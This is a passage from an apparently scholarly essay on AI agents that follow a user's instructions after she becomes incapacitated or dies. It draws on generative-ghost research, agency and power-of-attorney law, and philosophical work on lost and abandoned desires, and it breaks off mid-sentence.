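The agent could fill the gaps by imitating Marta and answering as she would have. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) uses the term "generative ghost" for an AI agent that represents a dead person. Unlike simpler chatbots that only repeat what someone wrote, a ghost can produce new material in character, such as an opinion on an event that happened after the person's death. It may also be able to act, for example by earning money for the family. A similar agent representing a living person is a "generative clone", and it becomes a ghost when the person dies.

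The paper sets out seven design choices, based on an analysis of existing services and speculation about future ones. The choices therefore describe what people could build, but they aren't evidence of what works.

| Design choice | Options | Marta's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | The person creates it, or somebody else does | Marta created it |
| Deployment timeline | In use before death, or only afterwards | Before |
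| Anthropomorphism | Speaks as the person, or about them | Her instructions require neither |
| Multiplicity | One ghost, or several for different audiences | One |
| Cutoff date | Stays as the person was, or evolves | Marta never said |
| Embodiment | A robot or avatar, or purely virtual | Virtual |
| Representee | A human, or a non-human such as a pet | Human |

The cutoff date matters most for the bird records. An agent fixed at Year 3 would apply Marta's old views to a website or a bird population that had since changed. An evolving agent could adapt, but Morris and Brubaker warn that an evolving ghost may come to differ substantially from the person. By Year 8 it might have developed views on nest sites that Marta never held. The deployment timeline also goes directly from life to death, with no stage for Years 4 to 6, when Marta is alive but can no longer correct an agent speaking for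 her.

Morris and Brubaker suggest that a clone's behaviour or abilities should probably change once it becomes a ghost. They also note that a ghost might end because the family can't afford the fees, the company closes, a government bans it or the software becomes obsolete. They call this a "second death", because the bereaved may grieve again. Marta's family might miss an agent that had been writing to them in her voice, though probably not one that only renewed her subscriptions.

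The system in Meta's patent, mentioned earlier, would imitate users without waiting for their instructions. Meta applied for the patent in November 2023, and it covers users who take a long break from social media as well as those who have died, according to Fast Company (2026). The system would monitor the posts in the absent user's feed, use a language model trained on the user's past activity to predict how they would respond, and then like or comment in their name, as Bennett and Bennett explain. It might also hold chats or video calls.

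According to the patent, a user's absence affects other people's experience of the platform, and the effect is "much more severe and permanent" after a death (Munis, 2026, *Want to live forever?*). A Meta spokesperson told Munis that the company has "no plans to move forward with this example". Companies often patent things they never build. Microsoft filed a patent in 2017 for a chatbot based on a person's messages and posts, and later said it had no plans to develop it.

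The system in Meta's patent would start from a prediction of what Marta might have posted, rather than from something she asked for, as her own agent at least would. That system could stay active for years without fulfilling any wish of hers. It could also hide her silence from friends who might otherwise have checked on her.

Researchers have begun to test how people respond to such imitations. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50 for *Designing Conversations with the Dead* and asked each to describe someone they had lost. Each participant then chatted over Zoom for about 20 minutes with an AI ghost that spoke as the dead person and for another 20 with one that spoke about them, in random order. A hidden operator passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited the replies, which took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive. Participants knew about the operator.

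Participants generally found the ghost that spoke as the dead person more vivid than the third-person version, though several worried that they or a relative might come to depend on it. Many ignored the difference and addressed the third-person version as "grandma" or "grandpa". Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. One man's ghost of his stepfather had the stepfather's background right, but the man stopped believing in it after a single greeting his stepfather would never have used.

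The sixteen participants were volunteers willing to try such a system, and the study covered one session, so its results can't show how most bereaved people would react or what happens after a year. Manning and colleagues, who include Brubaker, knew of no earlier study in which people had used a generative ghost themselves. Research in 2025 was still largely about expectations. *Generative Horcrux* (Lai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Lei and colleagues of people's perceptions and concerns. It proposes a three-hour workshop, with fewer than 20 participants, on physical objects to house a ghost, but reports no results.

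None of this work tests an agent that carries out a dead person's instructions. The participants were also the bereaved, not the people whose wishes were at stake. But the preference for what feels right suggests a risk for Marta. If her agent explained its decision about the nest sites in her voice and phrasing, her family might accept the decision as hers even if the agent had only guessed what she wanted.

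## Legal authority after incapacity and after death

Even if Marta's AI agent has an exact record of what she wanted, it may have no authority to act on it. The law of agency has fairly clear rules about when a human agent's authority ends. Those rules don't apply directly to software, but courts and lawyers are likely to start from them.

### How a human agent's authority ends

In agency law, the person an agent acts for is the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes the main US rules, which are judge-made, and courts often follow its summary. Agency exists when the principal and the agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent has actual authority if, when they act, they reasonably believe from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants them to act that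 way.

Incapacity is a problem for an agent's authority because the principal must be able to control the agent. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) quote an official comment on the Restatement, under which the principal must keep the capacity to assess the agent's work, give instructions and end the relationship. Meiklejohn likewise argues in the Indiana Law Journal that an agent should have no authority once the principal can't understand the agent's acts and approve or disapprove of them.

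Under the Restatement, the principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. The termination also takes effect against a third party, such as a shop, once that party has notice. Loss of capacity works similarly, except that the agent or third party must have notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled that the principal lacks capacity. A broker doesn't lose authority merely by hearing that a client has had a stroke, because the client may recover.

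An agent can also lose authority when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree to the agent acting for them. But a third party who doesn't know this may still be able to rely on the agent's apparent authority, for as long as it is reasonable to believe the agent has actual authority.

Older law gave third parties less protection. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, an agent acted after his principal, Weber, had died. The court treated the act as void even though Bridgman, who dealt with the agent, had no notice of the death. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* explains that the Restatement's second edition kept the general rule that death ended an agent's authority even without notice. The newer rule shifts some of the risk from people who deal honestly with an agent to the principal's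 estate. In 2004, the Michigan Supreme Court held in *In re Capuzzi Estate* that a principal's death doesn't undo what an agent has already finished.

### Why a durable power ends at death

Ordinary agency ends when the principal loses capacity, which is when many people most need somebody to act for them. A durable power of attorney survives incapacity because the principal agreed to this in writing while still competent. The Restatement also allows a document that gives the agent authority only once the principal loses capacity. The principal accepts being unable to supervise the agent so that someone they chose can pay the rent and manage their money. Without such a document, a relative may have to ask a court to appoint a guardian.

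After death, the principal no longer has living expenses, and their property forms an estate. An executor, or an administrator if there is no will, collects the property, pays the debts and distributes what remains. An agent who kept spending would be using money that creditors and heirs now have claims to.

Many statutes protect an agent who doesn't know that the principal has died. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice*, an agent with a durable power of attorney who acts in good faith and without actual knowledge of the death can still bind the people who inherit. The Virginia Code has a similar rule for agents who don't know that their authority has ended.

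In England and Wales, the equivalent document is a lasting power of attorney under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. It also survives incapacity and ends at death, but nobody can use it until the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it. The attorney, who holds the power, must be an adult or, for property and money, a trust corporation, so Marta couldn't appoint her AI agent. Attorneys must act in the best interests of the person who appointed them and consider that person's past and present wishes. They may make only limited gifts, mainly on customary occasions such as birthdays or to charities, unless the Court of Protection allows more.

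### A cheque that outlasts its writer

Banks have long had to deal with instructions from customers who have since died. Section 4-405 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model set of business laws that US states adopt, covers cheques and similar items. Under the West Virginia Legislature's version, *Death or incompetence of customer*, a customer's death doesn't end the bank's authority to pay until the bank knows of the death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act on it.

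Suppose a woman writes her plumber a cheque on 28 May and dies on 1 June. If the cheque reaches her bank on 2 June, before anyone has told the bank about her death, the bank can pay it. If her son tells the bank on 3 June and the cheque arrives on 8 June, the bank may still pay, because it has ten days from the date of death, until 11 June, to pay cheques she wrote on or before that date. If the bank pays, the plumber does not have to make a claim against the estate.

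The son could stop the payment sooner. Anyone claiming an interest in the account, including an administrator of the estate, can order the bank not to pay, according to BankersOnline's *UCC*, which answers a question about a son in this situation.

If the woman had a stroke on 1 June instead, the bank would keep its authority until it knew that a court had declared her incompetent. A phone call from her son about the stroke wouldn't end that authority. This rule spares bank staff from judging customers' mental capacity, but it can leave an incapacitated customer's account open to payments for a long time.

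The ten-day rule does little to justify an AI agent's continued spending. The woman chose the plumber and the amount before she died, whereas an agent renewing a subscription on 3 June would be creating a new payment. Many electronic transfers also fall under different rules. But what the bank knows matters, which helps explain how Pia Farrenkopf's payments could continue for years without anyone at the bank doing anything wrong.

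### Which instruction controls an account

US law also has rules for settling conflicts between a digital legacy tool and a will. The Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, which most states have adopted in some form, covers access to a person's accounts by executors, trustees and agents with a power of attorney. An analysis by the Wisconsin Legislature sets out its order of priority:

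1. a direction the user gave in an online tool;
2. a direction in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record;
3. the company's terms of service.

An online tool takes priority over a will only if it lets users change or delete their choice at any time. Suppose Marta's will leaves her emails to her grandson, but she chose a friend to receive them in Google's Inactive Account Manager. Under the Act, Google can follow the setting. If she had never used the tool, her will would override a standard term in Google's agreement. Wisconsin's bill departed from the model order of priority, so the result can depend on the state.

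The Act gives this priority to only some website settings. In New Mexico's version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, an online tool lets a user give directions about disclosing digital assets to a third person. If Marta uses a menu option to tell an AI agent to keep paying her grandson after her death, she isn't giving that kind of direction, and her instruction wouldn't become part of her will merely because the agent had saved it.

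### How the law treats an AI agent's acts

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), describes an apparent consensus on this point and quotes a Restatement comment that a computer program can't act as a principal or an agent. Desai and Riedl's reasons are that software can't consent to the relationship and doesn't fear the lawsuits and lost pay that discipline human agents.

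Even so, software can create contracts for people. The definition of "electronic agent" in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is broad and probably includes modern AI agents, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). Under the act, a contract doesn't fail merely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Forty-nine states have adopted a similar model law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. For example, under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it.

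These laws clearly cover a user who is asleep while an agent buys concert tickets, but they don't specify whether the purchase would be attributable to a user who had died or lost capacity. A court could treat the software as Marta's tool, so that its acts count as hers. It would then have to decide whether to assess her capacity in Year 1, when she was competent and gave the instruction, or in Year 4, when she was incapacitated and the software sent the order.

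In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore decision about automated cryptocurrency trading, the company running the trading program had to accept the consequences of its trades, even if nobody had foreseen them (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The dissenting judge thought it a fiction to attribute a programmer's intention to an algorithm at the moment it acted. That fiction would be even harder to accept if the programmer had died before then.

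A court could instead apply the rules for human agents by analogy, but it would then have to decide what counts as notice. Suppose a hospital emails Marta to arrange permanent care, and her AI agent processes the message. If that counts as notice, the agent's authority ends then. If only a person can have notice, its authority might continue until a relative or the company running the software finds out. The agent could then keep its authority longer than a human assistant who had read much less of her medical correspondence.

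Recent law concentrates on stopping people and companies from blaming their software, rather than on legal authority after incapacity or death. California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, PYMNTS reports. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable, according to Baker McKenzie.

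English law may reach a similar result through different reasoning. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) summarises the taskforce's position that an AI isn't a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its conduct as an employer can be for an employee's. The person using the AI may still be liable for their own negligence or under a contract. The statement doesn't bind courts, though judges will probably consider it.

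The user's consent may not be enough either. In March 2026 a US federal court granted an injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been logging in to people's Amazon accounts at their request. The court thought Amazon was likely to win its claim that the agent also needed Amazon's permission. According to Baker McKenzie, the injunction is on hold during an appeal. If Amazon wins, a valid instruction from Marta might not entitle her agent to use a concert hall's website against the hall's wishes.

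Blycha and colleagues call the lack of clear answers a "legal attribution gap" and propose registering each AI agent to an identifiable legal person. They are promoting their own system, but the gap does exist for users who have died. Baker McKenzie found few US laws or decisions that mention AI agents, and none of those it discusses deals with a dead or incapacitated user.

### Marta's three instructions under these rules

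Marta's position in Years 4 to 6 depends largely on whether she gave someone a durable or lasting power of attorney. If she chose her daughter, the daughter could keep using the AI agent as a tool but would be responsible for what she let it do. She could cancel the concert subscription, and her mother's distress in crowds would be a strong reason to do so. If Marta chose nobody, a court might need to appoint someone. Until then, the concert hall might reasonably treat each automatic renewal as valid, because its staff would not know she was ill.

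The daughter could also let the agent publish the bird records in Year 5, if her power covered them. She could use software to prepare an index, but she should probably decide for herself whether to reveal the nest sites, because Marta trusted her to make that choice.

The payments of £200 a month are more difficult, even though Marta clearly wanted them and they harm nobody. They are gifts, and an English attorney may make gifts only on certain occasions, which don't easily cover regular support for a grandson's training. The daughter might need the Court of Protection's approval or, in the US, a power of attorney that expressly allowed gifts.

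The executor takes over from Year 7. They can cancel the concerts, though the estate may owe money for a season the agent booked before Marta died. In Version B, the copyright in the bird records belongs to the estate or to whoever inherits it, so the agent needs the owner's permission to publish in Year 8. If it publishes without permission, Marta's instruction may not be a defence for whoever is running the agent.

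The monthly payments should stop unless her will provides for them, and the executor may be able to recover any that the agent makes after her death. Marta could have avoided this by putting money in a trust in Year 1. The trustee would own the money for the grandson's benefit, so neither her stroke nor her death would end the trustee's authority to pay him. Her AI agent could help a human trustee with the work, but it couldn't be the trustee because it can't own property or be sued, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* explains.

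Legal authority can depend on facts that make no obvious difference to Marta's well-being. If the executor approves publication of the bird records in Year 8, publication is lawful. It may be unlawful if the executor never answers the agent's email and the agent publishes anyway. Marta's wish comes true either way, and if that benefits her, it is hard to see why the benefit should depend on the executor's reply. The Year 4 renewal might likewise be binding because the concert hall did not know about her stroke, but that would not make the evening any less frightening for her.

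## Changing one's mind, losing capacity and dying: how a desire ends

By the time the agent publishes Marta's bird records in Year 5, her stroke has ended her wish to have them published. Suppose she had instead stayed well, decided in Year 3 that the records were too patchy to publish, and forgotten to tell the agent. She would still have no wish for publication in Year 5, but publishing the records would look more like a mistake than a favour.

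An abandoned desire is one that ends because the person changes their mind, while a lost desire ends through impairment or death without a change of mind. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference affects how well a person's life goes. Determining when a desire has ended also takes some care, because people rarely think about most of what they want.

### Desires nobody is thinking about

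In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Ben wants a new pair of skates for two or three months before he gets them. For most of that time the desire stays at the back of his mind. Philosophers call a desire "occurrent" while it is playing some part in a person's mind and "standing" while it isn't. This sense of "standing" is unrelated to standing instructions.

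According to the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This explains how Ben can want skates while he is thinking about lunch. A disposition can exist without being triggered, just as a glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Someone who is asleep or drugged can therefore still want a mango. If Marta had been under anaesthetic when the agent published her records in Year 2, the agent would have given her something she still wanted.

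Standing desires help to explain what people notice and enjoy. Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen and is delighted because she already wanted to try new teas. This is a reason to doubt the view, held by some philosophers, that only occurrent desires are real and the rest are dispositions to produce desires. That view would also have odd results for well-being. Publication in Year 2 might satisfy Marta's desire at three in the afternoon, while she was working on the index, but at three in the morning she might have no desire for it to satisfy.

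Philosophers disagree about what makes a state occurrent. Bartlett rejects the two usual answers, that such states are conscious or that they are dispositions being manifested, and proposes that they are active states (*Occurrent states*, 2018). Marta's case doesn't depend on who is right, provided that dormant desires count as desires.

Incapacity is a harder case than sleep because an illness can remove a desire or only the ability to express it. A stroke may take away someone's speech and movement without changing their wishes. The action-based theory has trouble explaining how a patient who can no longer do anything could still have desires. On a rival theory, wanting something to be true is being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so that patient can still have desires. An agent that gets no reply from its user can't tell whether the user has lost the wish or only the ability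 to express it.

In gradual dementia, a desire may not end on any particular day. On holistic theories, having a desire means having enough of its typical features, such as acting on it, taking pleasure in it and paying attention to reasons for it, and "enough" is vague. Suppose Marta had developed dementia instead of having a stroke. She might first stop working on the index but still brighten when someone mentioned publishing it, and a year later brighten only at pictures of birds. One bad afternoon would be weak evidence that she had lost the desire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who are sleepy or low do less for a child they love without caring any less about the child's welfare.

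A permanent loss of the relevant capacity ends the disposition itself, though related dispositions can survive. Stout (2022), in *Dormant and active emotional states*, distinguishes an emotional state, which can lie dormant, from the sensitivity that gives rise to it. Desires seem to allow the same distinction. Marta's continuing love of music is a sensitivity that can produce new desires, such as a wish to hear a particular record tonight, but it doesn't show that she still has her old desire to go to concerts. The debate about advance directives addresses how far people with dementia can still value things. In the example as described, Marta's wishes about the records and the payments have ended completely.

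### Desires with a condition built in

Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A person may want to go for a walk this evening, but only if they still want to when evening comes. *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires* (Asker, 2024) illustrates this with an example from earlier writers. For years Chris has wanted to listen to rock music on his 50th birthday. A week beforehand his tastes start to change, and on the day he wants easy listening, and his friends play it.

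If Chris wanted rock only on condition that he would still want it, his friends haven't let him down. The condition fails, which cancels the desire, so the music neither satisfies nor frustrates it. Similarly, a bet on a match that never takes place is cancelled, so nobody wins or loses.

Cancellation has to be a separate outcome. In standard logic, the statement "if I want rock on my birthday, I hear rock" is true whenever its first half is false. If its truth were enough to satisfy Chris's desire, he would get what he wanted by losing interest in rock, and this would count as a benefit to him. Treating the desire as cancelled avoids that result.

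Other desires about the future have no such condition. When the British philosopher Derek Parfit was young, he wanted above all to become a poet, whether or not he would still want it as an adult. Asker adds the example of a Buddhist who wants to remain one in old age even if her faith has gone by then, though she would prefer to keep both the faith and the wish for it. *Desire Satisfactionism and Time* (Sarch, 2013) quotes Krister Bykvist, who thinks that preferences expressing ideals all seem to be unconditional in this way. Asker claims only that they often are.

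Desires about what happens after death make sense only if they are unconditional. As Heathwood (2025) points out in *Posthumous Harm*, nobody wants to be cremated only if they still want it when the time comes.

An unconditional desire can still end. The Buddhist might convert and come to want, just as unconditionally, to die a Christian. Her conversion wouldn't make her earlier desire conditional, so cancellation doesn't explain how it ended.

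### Asker's two principles

Asker begins with a principle that defenders of posthumous harm commonly use in some form. On the Desire Principle, an act or event E harms a person B if:

1. B wants a proposition P to be true, and
2. E makes P false.

Under a matching principle for benefits, E benefits B if B wants P to be true and E makes P true. Both principles give only a sufficient condition, so harm and benefit may also have other sources. Asker assumes that the harm occurs while the person has the desire, though her argument doesn't depend on any particular view about timing.

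Suppose Chris's wish for rock was unconditional. The Desire Principle then implies that his friends harm him by playing the music he now prefers. Many people find that hard to accept, and philosophers call it the problem of changing desires. One solution, which Steven Luper has defended, is the Modified Desire Principle. It keeps the first two conditions and adds a third:

3. B will not abandon the desire for P before the time that P is about.

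Chris abandoned his desire, so the modified principle doesn't imply any harm to him. The third condition mentions only abandonment, and someone who loses a desire by dying or having a disabling stroke hasn't abandoned it. Frustrating that desire can still harm them.

### Andy's two poems

Asker supports the distinction with a case in which one man's desires end in both ways. Andy wants exactly one poem read at his 80th birthday party. He first chooses Maya Angelou's *Still I Rise*, but after careful thought he changes his mind and chooses her poem *On Aging*. Both desires are unconditional. A few days before the party, a stroke leaves him unable to want anything as complex as a poem, and his family reads *On Aging*.

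If both desires count and, for simplicity, have equal weight, either poem satisfies one and frustrates the other, so the choice makes no difference to Andy. If abandoned desires don't count, only his desire for *On Aging* matters.

| Which desires count | Family reads *On Aging* | Family reads *Still I Rise* |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Only the one he never abandoned | +1 | −1 |

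Most people would probably think the family should read *On Aging*. Asker suggests that Andy could reasonably complain if they read the other poem, and that the best explanation may be that only his later desire affects his well-being.

She counts the switch between poems as abandoning a desire, but she doesn't count the stroke. Her test is whether the person changed their mind, consciously or not, rather than whether the change was voluntary, because people can rarely drop a desire at will and many desires fade without anyone noticing. Andy reconsidered which poem he wanted, but the stroke involved no reconsideration. The test is easy to apply to a sudden stroke, but much harder to apply to someone who slowly loses interest in birdwatching at 78 and is diagnosed with dementia at 80.

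Another possible explanation of the case is that respect for Andy requires the family to follow his latest considered decision, even if neither reading benefits him. Asker allows for this by saying that his later desire should win if either desire is relevant to his well-being at all. So the case gives some reason to rank lost desires above abandoned ones, but it can't show that satisfying a lost desire benefits anyone.

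Heathwood doubts that the cause of the change matters so much. He uses an example from Richard Brandt, whose son, at six, wanted to ride a roller coaster when he turned fifty. Hardly anyone thinks the son must ride it at fifty if he has long since changed his mind. If he instead lost the desire because he hit his head, it still seems fine to ignore the desire, although he never abandoned it.

This is a good objection to any view on which every lost desire counts. It applies less clearly to Andy, who chose his poem as an adult, after careful thought and shortly before he lost the ability to choose. A six-year-old's plan for his fiftieth birthday would probably not have lasted anyway. Asker could say that the child's desire was never the kind that affects his well-being, but she would then have to explain which desires are.

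### Promises and wills

Asker also compares desires with promises. A promises to display B's artwork in a gallery no matter what, but B later loses interest and tells A not to bother. The promise no longer gives A any reason to display the work, even though it was unconditional.

Wills are similar. In Asker's example, parents sign a will dividing their estate equally between two children. They later become estranged from one child and write a new will leaving that child out. The old will no longer has any force as a will, though the new one may be unkind.

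One of Parfit's cases seems to support the opposite view. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the poor. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he makes his wife promise not to let him keep it. By the time he inherits, he has abandoned his ideals, and he asks her to let him keep the land. Many people think she still has a reason to refuse.

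Asker replies that the reason comes from the good the land would do the poor. She tests this by reversing the case. Suppose the young man first wants to keep the land and makes his wife promise to stop him giving it away, but later wants to give it away. Few people would feel that his wife ought to hold him to his earlier, greedier wish. If the reason came from the promise itself, the two cases should feel alike.

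These comparisons support the view that changing one's mind can remove the force of an earlier commitment. They also fit the other half of Asker's view, since a promise to B doesn't lapse because B has a stroke, and a will takes effect only when the person who made it is dead. But promises and wills get their force from moral and legal practices that have rules for cancelling them. In the gallery case, B tells A that the display no longer matters, but a desire can also end without anyone being told, and an AI agent would go on following an instruction its user had silently given up.

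### Boonin and Portmore against the third condition

David Boonin, whose book *Dead Wrong* (2019) argues that people can be harmed after they die, keeps the original Desire Principle. He points out that many desires like Chris's are conditional, so a change of taste cancels them. For unconditional desires, he separates two kinds of harm. An act harms someone in the whole-life sense if it reduces how far the world satisfies the desires they have across their entire life, and in the remaining-life sense if it reduces how far the world satisfies the desires they have from the time of the act onward.

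If Chris's wish for rock was unconditional, the easy-listening music harms him in the whole-life sense, because it frustrates a desire he had for years. It benefits him in the remaining-life sense, because it gives him what he wants from his birthday onwards. Boonin thinks the original result sounded absurd only because people were thinking about the rest of Chris's life.

In *David Boonin*, a review of the book, Timmerman (2022) reports that Boonin also thinks a bias towards the future might justify giving priority to the person's well-being from now on. In Parfit's well-known case of such a bias, a patient wakes up in hospital and learns that he either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour tomorrow. He would reasonably hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. Heathwood warns that this defence could leave nobody with a reason to avoid harming the dead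 by ignoring their wishes, if that harm lies in the past and past harms don't count when people decide what to do. He adds that the bias may be less reasonable for other people than for the patient, and less reasonable for frustrated desires than for pain.

Asker accepts that Boonin's distinction helps with Chris but argues that it fails for Andy. By his birthday Andy has no desires about poetry, so reading either poem would not affect his remaining life in this respect. Both desires count toward the whole-life total. The distinction therefore identifies the change caused by the stroke, but the change that seemed to matter was his switch from one poem to the other. The same is true of Alex, another of her characters, who makes the same switch between poems for his funeral and then dies.

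Boonin objects that the modified principle is ad hoc. According to Asker, he sees no reason why frustrating a desire should harm someone who lost it involuntarily but not someone who gave it up. She replies that this simply denies that a change of mind matters, when her examples are meant to make it plausible that it does. Neither has a decisive argument. Asker's view fits the usual reaction to Andy better, but she has no deeper theory of why a change of mind should remove a desire's effect on well-being.

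Douglas Portmore, who argues that desire theories can't plausibly account for posthumous harm, makes two further objections to the third condition. First, the condition can make a person's good depend on chance. If Alex keeps switching between the poems, the one that counts is whichever he happens to want when he dies, even if he would have switched back a day later. Second, the condition ignores how strong a desire was and how long it lasted. Someone may work towards a goal for decades and then drop it in a sudden infatuation with something else. It seems wrong that frustrating the old goal should do no harm while frustrating the new one does.

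Asker replies in part that the modified principle states only a sufficient condition for harm, so it leaves open whether frustrating the abandoned goal is harmful. The principle also implies harm in some cases where there seems to be none, such as the frustration of the infatuation. For those cases she suggests a fourth condition, that the desire be long-standing and stable. Others could replace it with whatever test they prefer for desires that matter to well-being.

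These answers are enough for her purpose, which is to show that some posthumous harms exist. They are less useful for deciding what an agent should do, because an instruction that meets a sufficient condition for harm is one whose neglect would harm the user, but an instruction that doesn't meet it may still not be safe to drop.

### How Marta's three desires ended

Marta's wish to go to concerts was probably conditional. Most people who renew a subscription want to go only for as long as they still want to be there, and if that was her condition, the stroke cancelled the desire. She might instead have had a different condition, such as still enjoying the music. If the stroke had left her with no wishes about concerts but able to enjoy one, only a desire that depended on enjoyment would still apply. Because she now finds crowds distressing, neither condition is met.

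But she might have wanted it unconditionally. Perhaps being a concertgoer was an ideal for her, as Buddhism was for the woman in Asker's example, and she dreaded becoming someone who stayed at home. Her present aversion comes from the stroke rather than from reconsideration, so by Asker's test she has lost the old desire without abandoning it. Taking her to the hall would then benefit her in Boonin's whole-life sense but harm her in the remaining-life sense, by frustrating her present desire to avoid crowds. Neither principle determines whether the benefit or the harm should take priority, and neither covers her fear, which is bad for her on almost any view.

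The wish to publish the bird records is much more like the desire to be a poet. After thirty years of work, Marta's wish probably didn't depend on her still having it on the day of publication. She lost that desire at the end of Year 3, three years before she died, so her death didn't end it. The modified principle therefore gives the same result for publication in Year 5 as for publication in Year 8. Anyone who thinks that only version A benefits her needs a reason other than how her desire ended.

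The payments probably don't depend on Marta continuing to want them either, but they do depend on her grandson staying in training. If he leaves the course in Year 5, the payments no longer fulfil her wish, although the agent's instruction is still to pay £200 a month.

| Instruction | Likely condition | How the desire ended | If the agent carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Concerts | That she still wants or enjoys them | The stroke cancelled it | It satisfies no earlier desire, and she is distressed |
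| (b) Bird records | None | Lost through the stroke | It benefits her in both versions, if lost desires count |
| (c) Payments | That her grandson is still training | Lost through the stroke | As for (b) while he trains, if desires about other people count |

### What the agent should have asked

An agent can't see any of this in the instructions themselves. "Renew my subscription every year" and "publish my records" look equally unconditional, and an agent that takes them literally will treat them alike. In Year 1, the agent needed to ask the question in Heathwood's version of the roller-coaster case. Heathwood imagines asking the boy whether he would like the ride "even if, on that day, you no longer want to?"

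That question is still too broad for Marta, because she could stop wanting something in several ways. She might want the agent to drop the records if she decides they aren't good enough, but to publish them if she becomes too ill to have an opinion. The agent would need to ask separately about a change of mind, an illness that leaves her with no view, an illness that makes her dislike what she asked for, and death. For the concerts, it could ask, "If you became ill and crowds frightened you, should I still send the car?" She would probably say no at once. For the payments, it should ask what the money is for and what would make the payments pointless.

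Her answers would be imperfect evidence about her desires. People are poor at imagining life with severe brain damage, and Marta might agree to something in Year 1 because the question seemed remote. Even a clear yes doesn't establish that acting on it would benefit her. Brandt's son might have said yes with complete conviction at six, but Heathwood finds it implausible that missing the ride at fifty would be bad for him in any way.

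The agent would also need to repeat its questions, perhaps at each annual renewal, and keep the dated answers with the instruction. If Marta had decided in Year 3 that the records were too patchy, she could have said so when the agent asked that autumn. If the agent had not asked, it would have only her wish from Year 1, and after the stroke it could not discover that she had abandoned that wish.

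## Views on which satisfying a past desire benefits the person

Suppose Marta's AI agent had asked her in Year 1 what to do with the bird records if she became too ill to care about them, and she had told it to publish them anyway. In Year 5 it would be clear what she had wanted, but not whether publishing the records benefited her.

On prior-desire views, satisfying a desire a person held earlier can benefit them, even if they no longer hold it when it is satisfied. Someone who accepts such a view can still exclude desires about other people's lives, desires the person wanted satisfied only if they still had them, and desires the person abandoned. None of these exclusions applies to Marta's wish about the records.

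Supporters of the claim disagree about when the benefit occurs. The answer affects whether Marta must be alive when the records are published to benefit, and whether a delay makes her worse off.

### When the benefit occurs

Dorsey (2011) argues in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* that the benefit occurs at the time of the desire. He imagines wanting, in 2010, to climb Mount Everest in 2012. During 2011 he comes to dislike the idea, but in 2012 circumstances force him to climb the mountain anyway. On this view, if the climb benefits him, it does so in 2010. Marta would likewise benefit in Years 1 to 3 from something her agent does in Year 5. Choo reports that Donald Bruckner gives the same answer for desires about the future.

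Dorsey holds that the climb benefited the man only while he wanted it, because what is good for someone has to appeal to them. The climb repelled him in 2012, so on this view it could not have benefited him then.

Richard (2013), in *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires*, suggests asking for whose sake the agent publishes the records. The natural answer is for the sake of Marta as she was in Years 1 to 3, when she hoped to see them in print, rather than Marta in Year 5, when they mean nothing to her. To say that the benefit occurs in Year 2 is then to say that Marta as she was that year receives it, which doesn't require anything to travel back through time. On this view, the interests of a person's earlier and later selves can conflict. If Marta in her youth had wanted the records kept private, publication would be bad for her as she was then and good for her as she was in Year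 2, which Richard accepts would be a real trade-off.

Many people still find the time-of-desire view hard to believe. In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble quotes Ben Bradley's example of Kate, a pianist who makes many sacrifices in September to practise for a concert at the end of the month. The concert goes brilliantly. If that made her better off throughout September, it is hard to see what she sacrificed. David Velleman similarly argues that success in adulthood may compensate for an unfortunate youth but doesn't make that youth any better.

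Brandt's son, at six, wanted to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Dorsey replies that a child's wish like this is almost always conditional on his still having it. But if a father knew that his son's wish was strong and unconditional, and could arrange the ride 44 years in advance, Dorsey thinks that doing so would make the boy better off. Bramble has found very few people, philosophers or otherwise, who accept this. Marta's wish makes the view more attractive because it came from an adult with thirty years of work behind it. However, how serious a wish is affects how much it counts, and doesn't explain how fulfilling it could improve an earlier year.

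H. E. Baber holds that the person benefits when the desired thing happens. Marta would begin to benefit in Year 5 in version A and in Year 8 in version B, although by then she no longer exists. Choo notes that Baber accepts this implication. The view also implies that Dorsey benefits while he is on the mountain and wishing he weren't.

A third answer puts the benefit at whichever time comes later, that of the desire or that of its object. Eden Lin formulated this view, which he calls asymmetrism, without endorsing it. He argues only that it is the best version of the desire theory for people who want to count desires that don't overlap in time with their objects. Forcehimes (2019), in *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits*, explains its appeal with a pair of cases:

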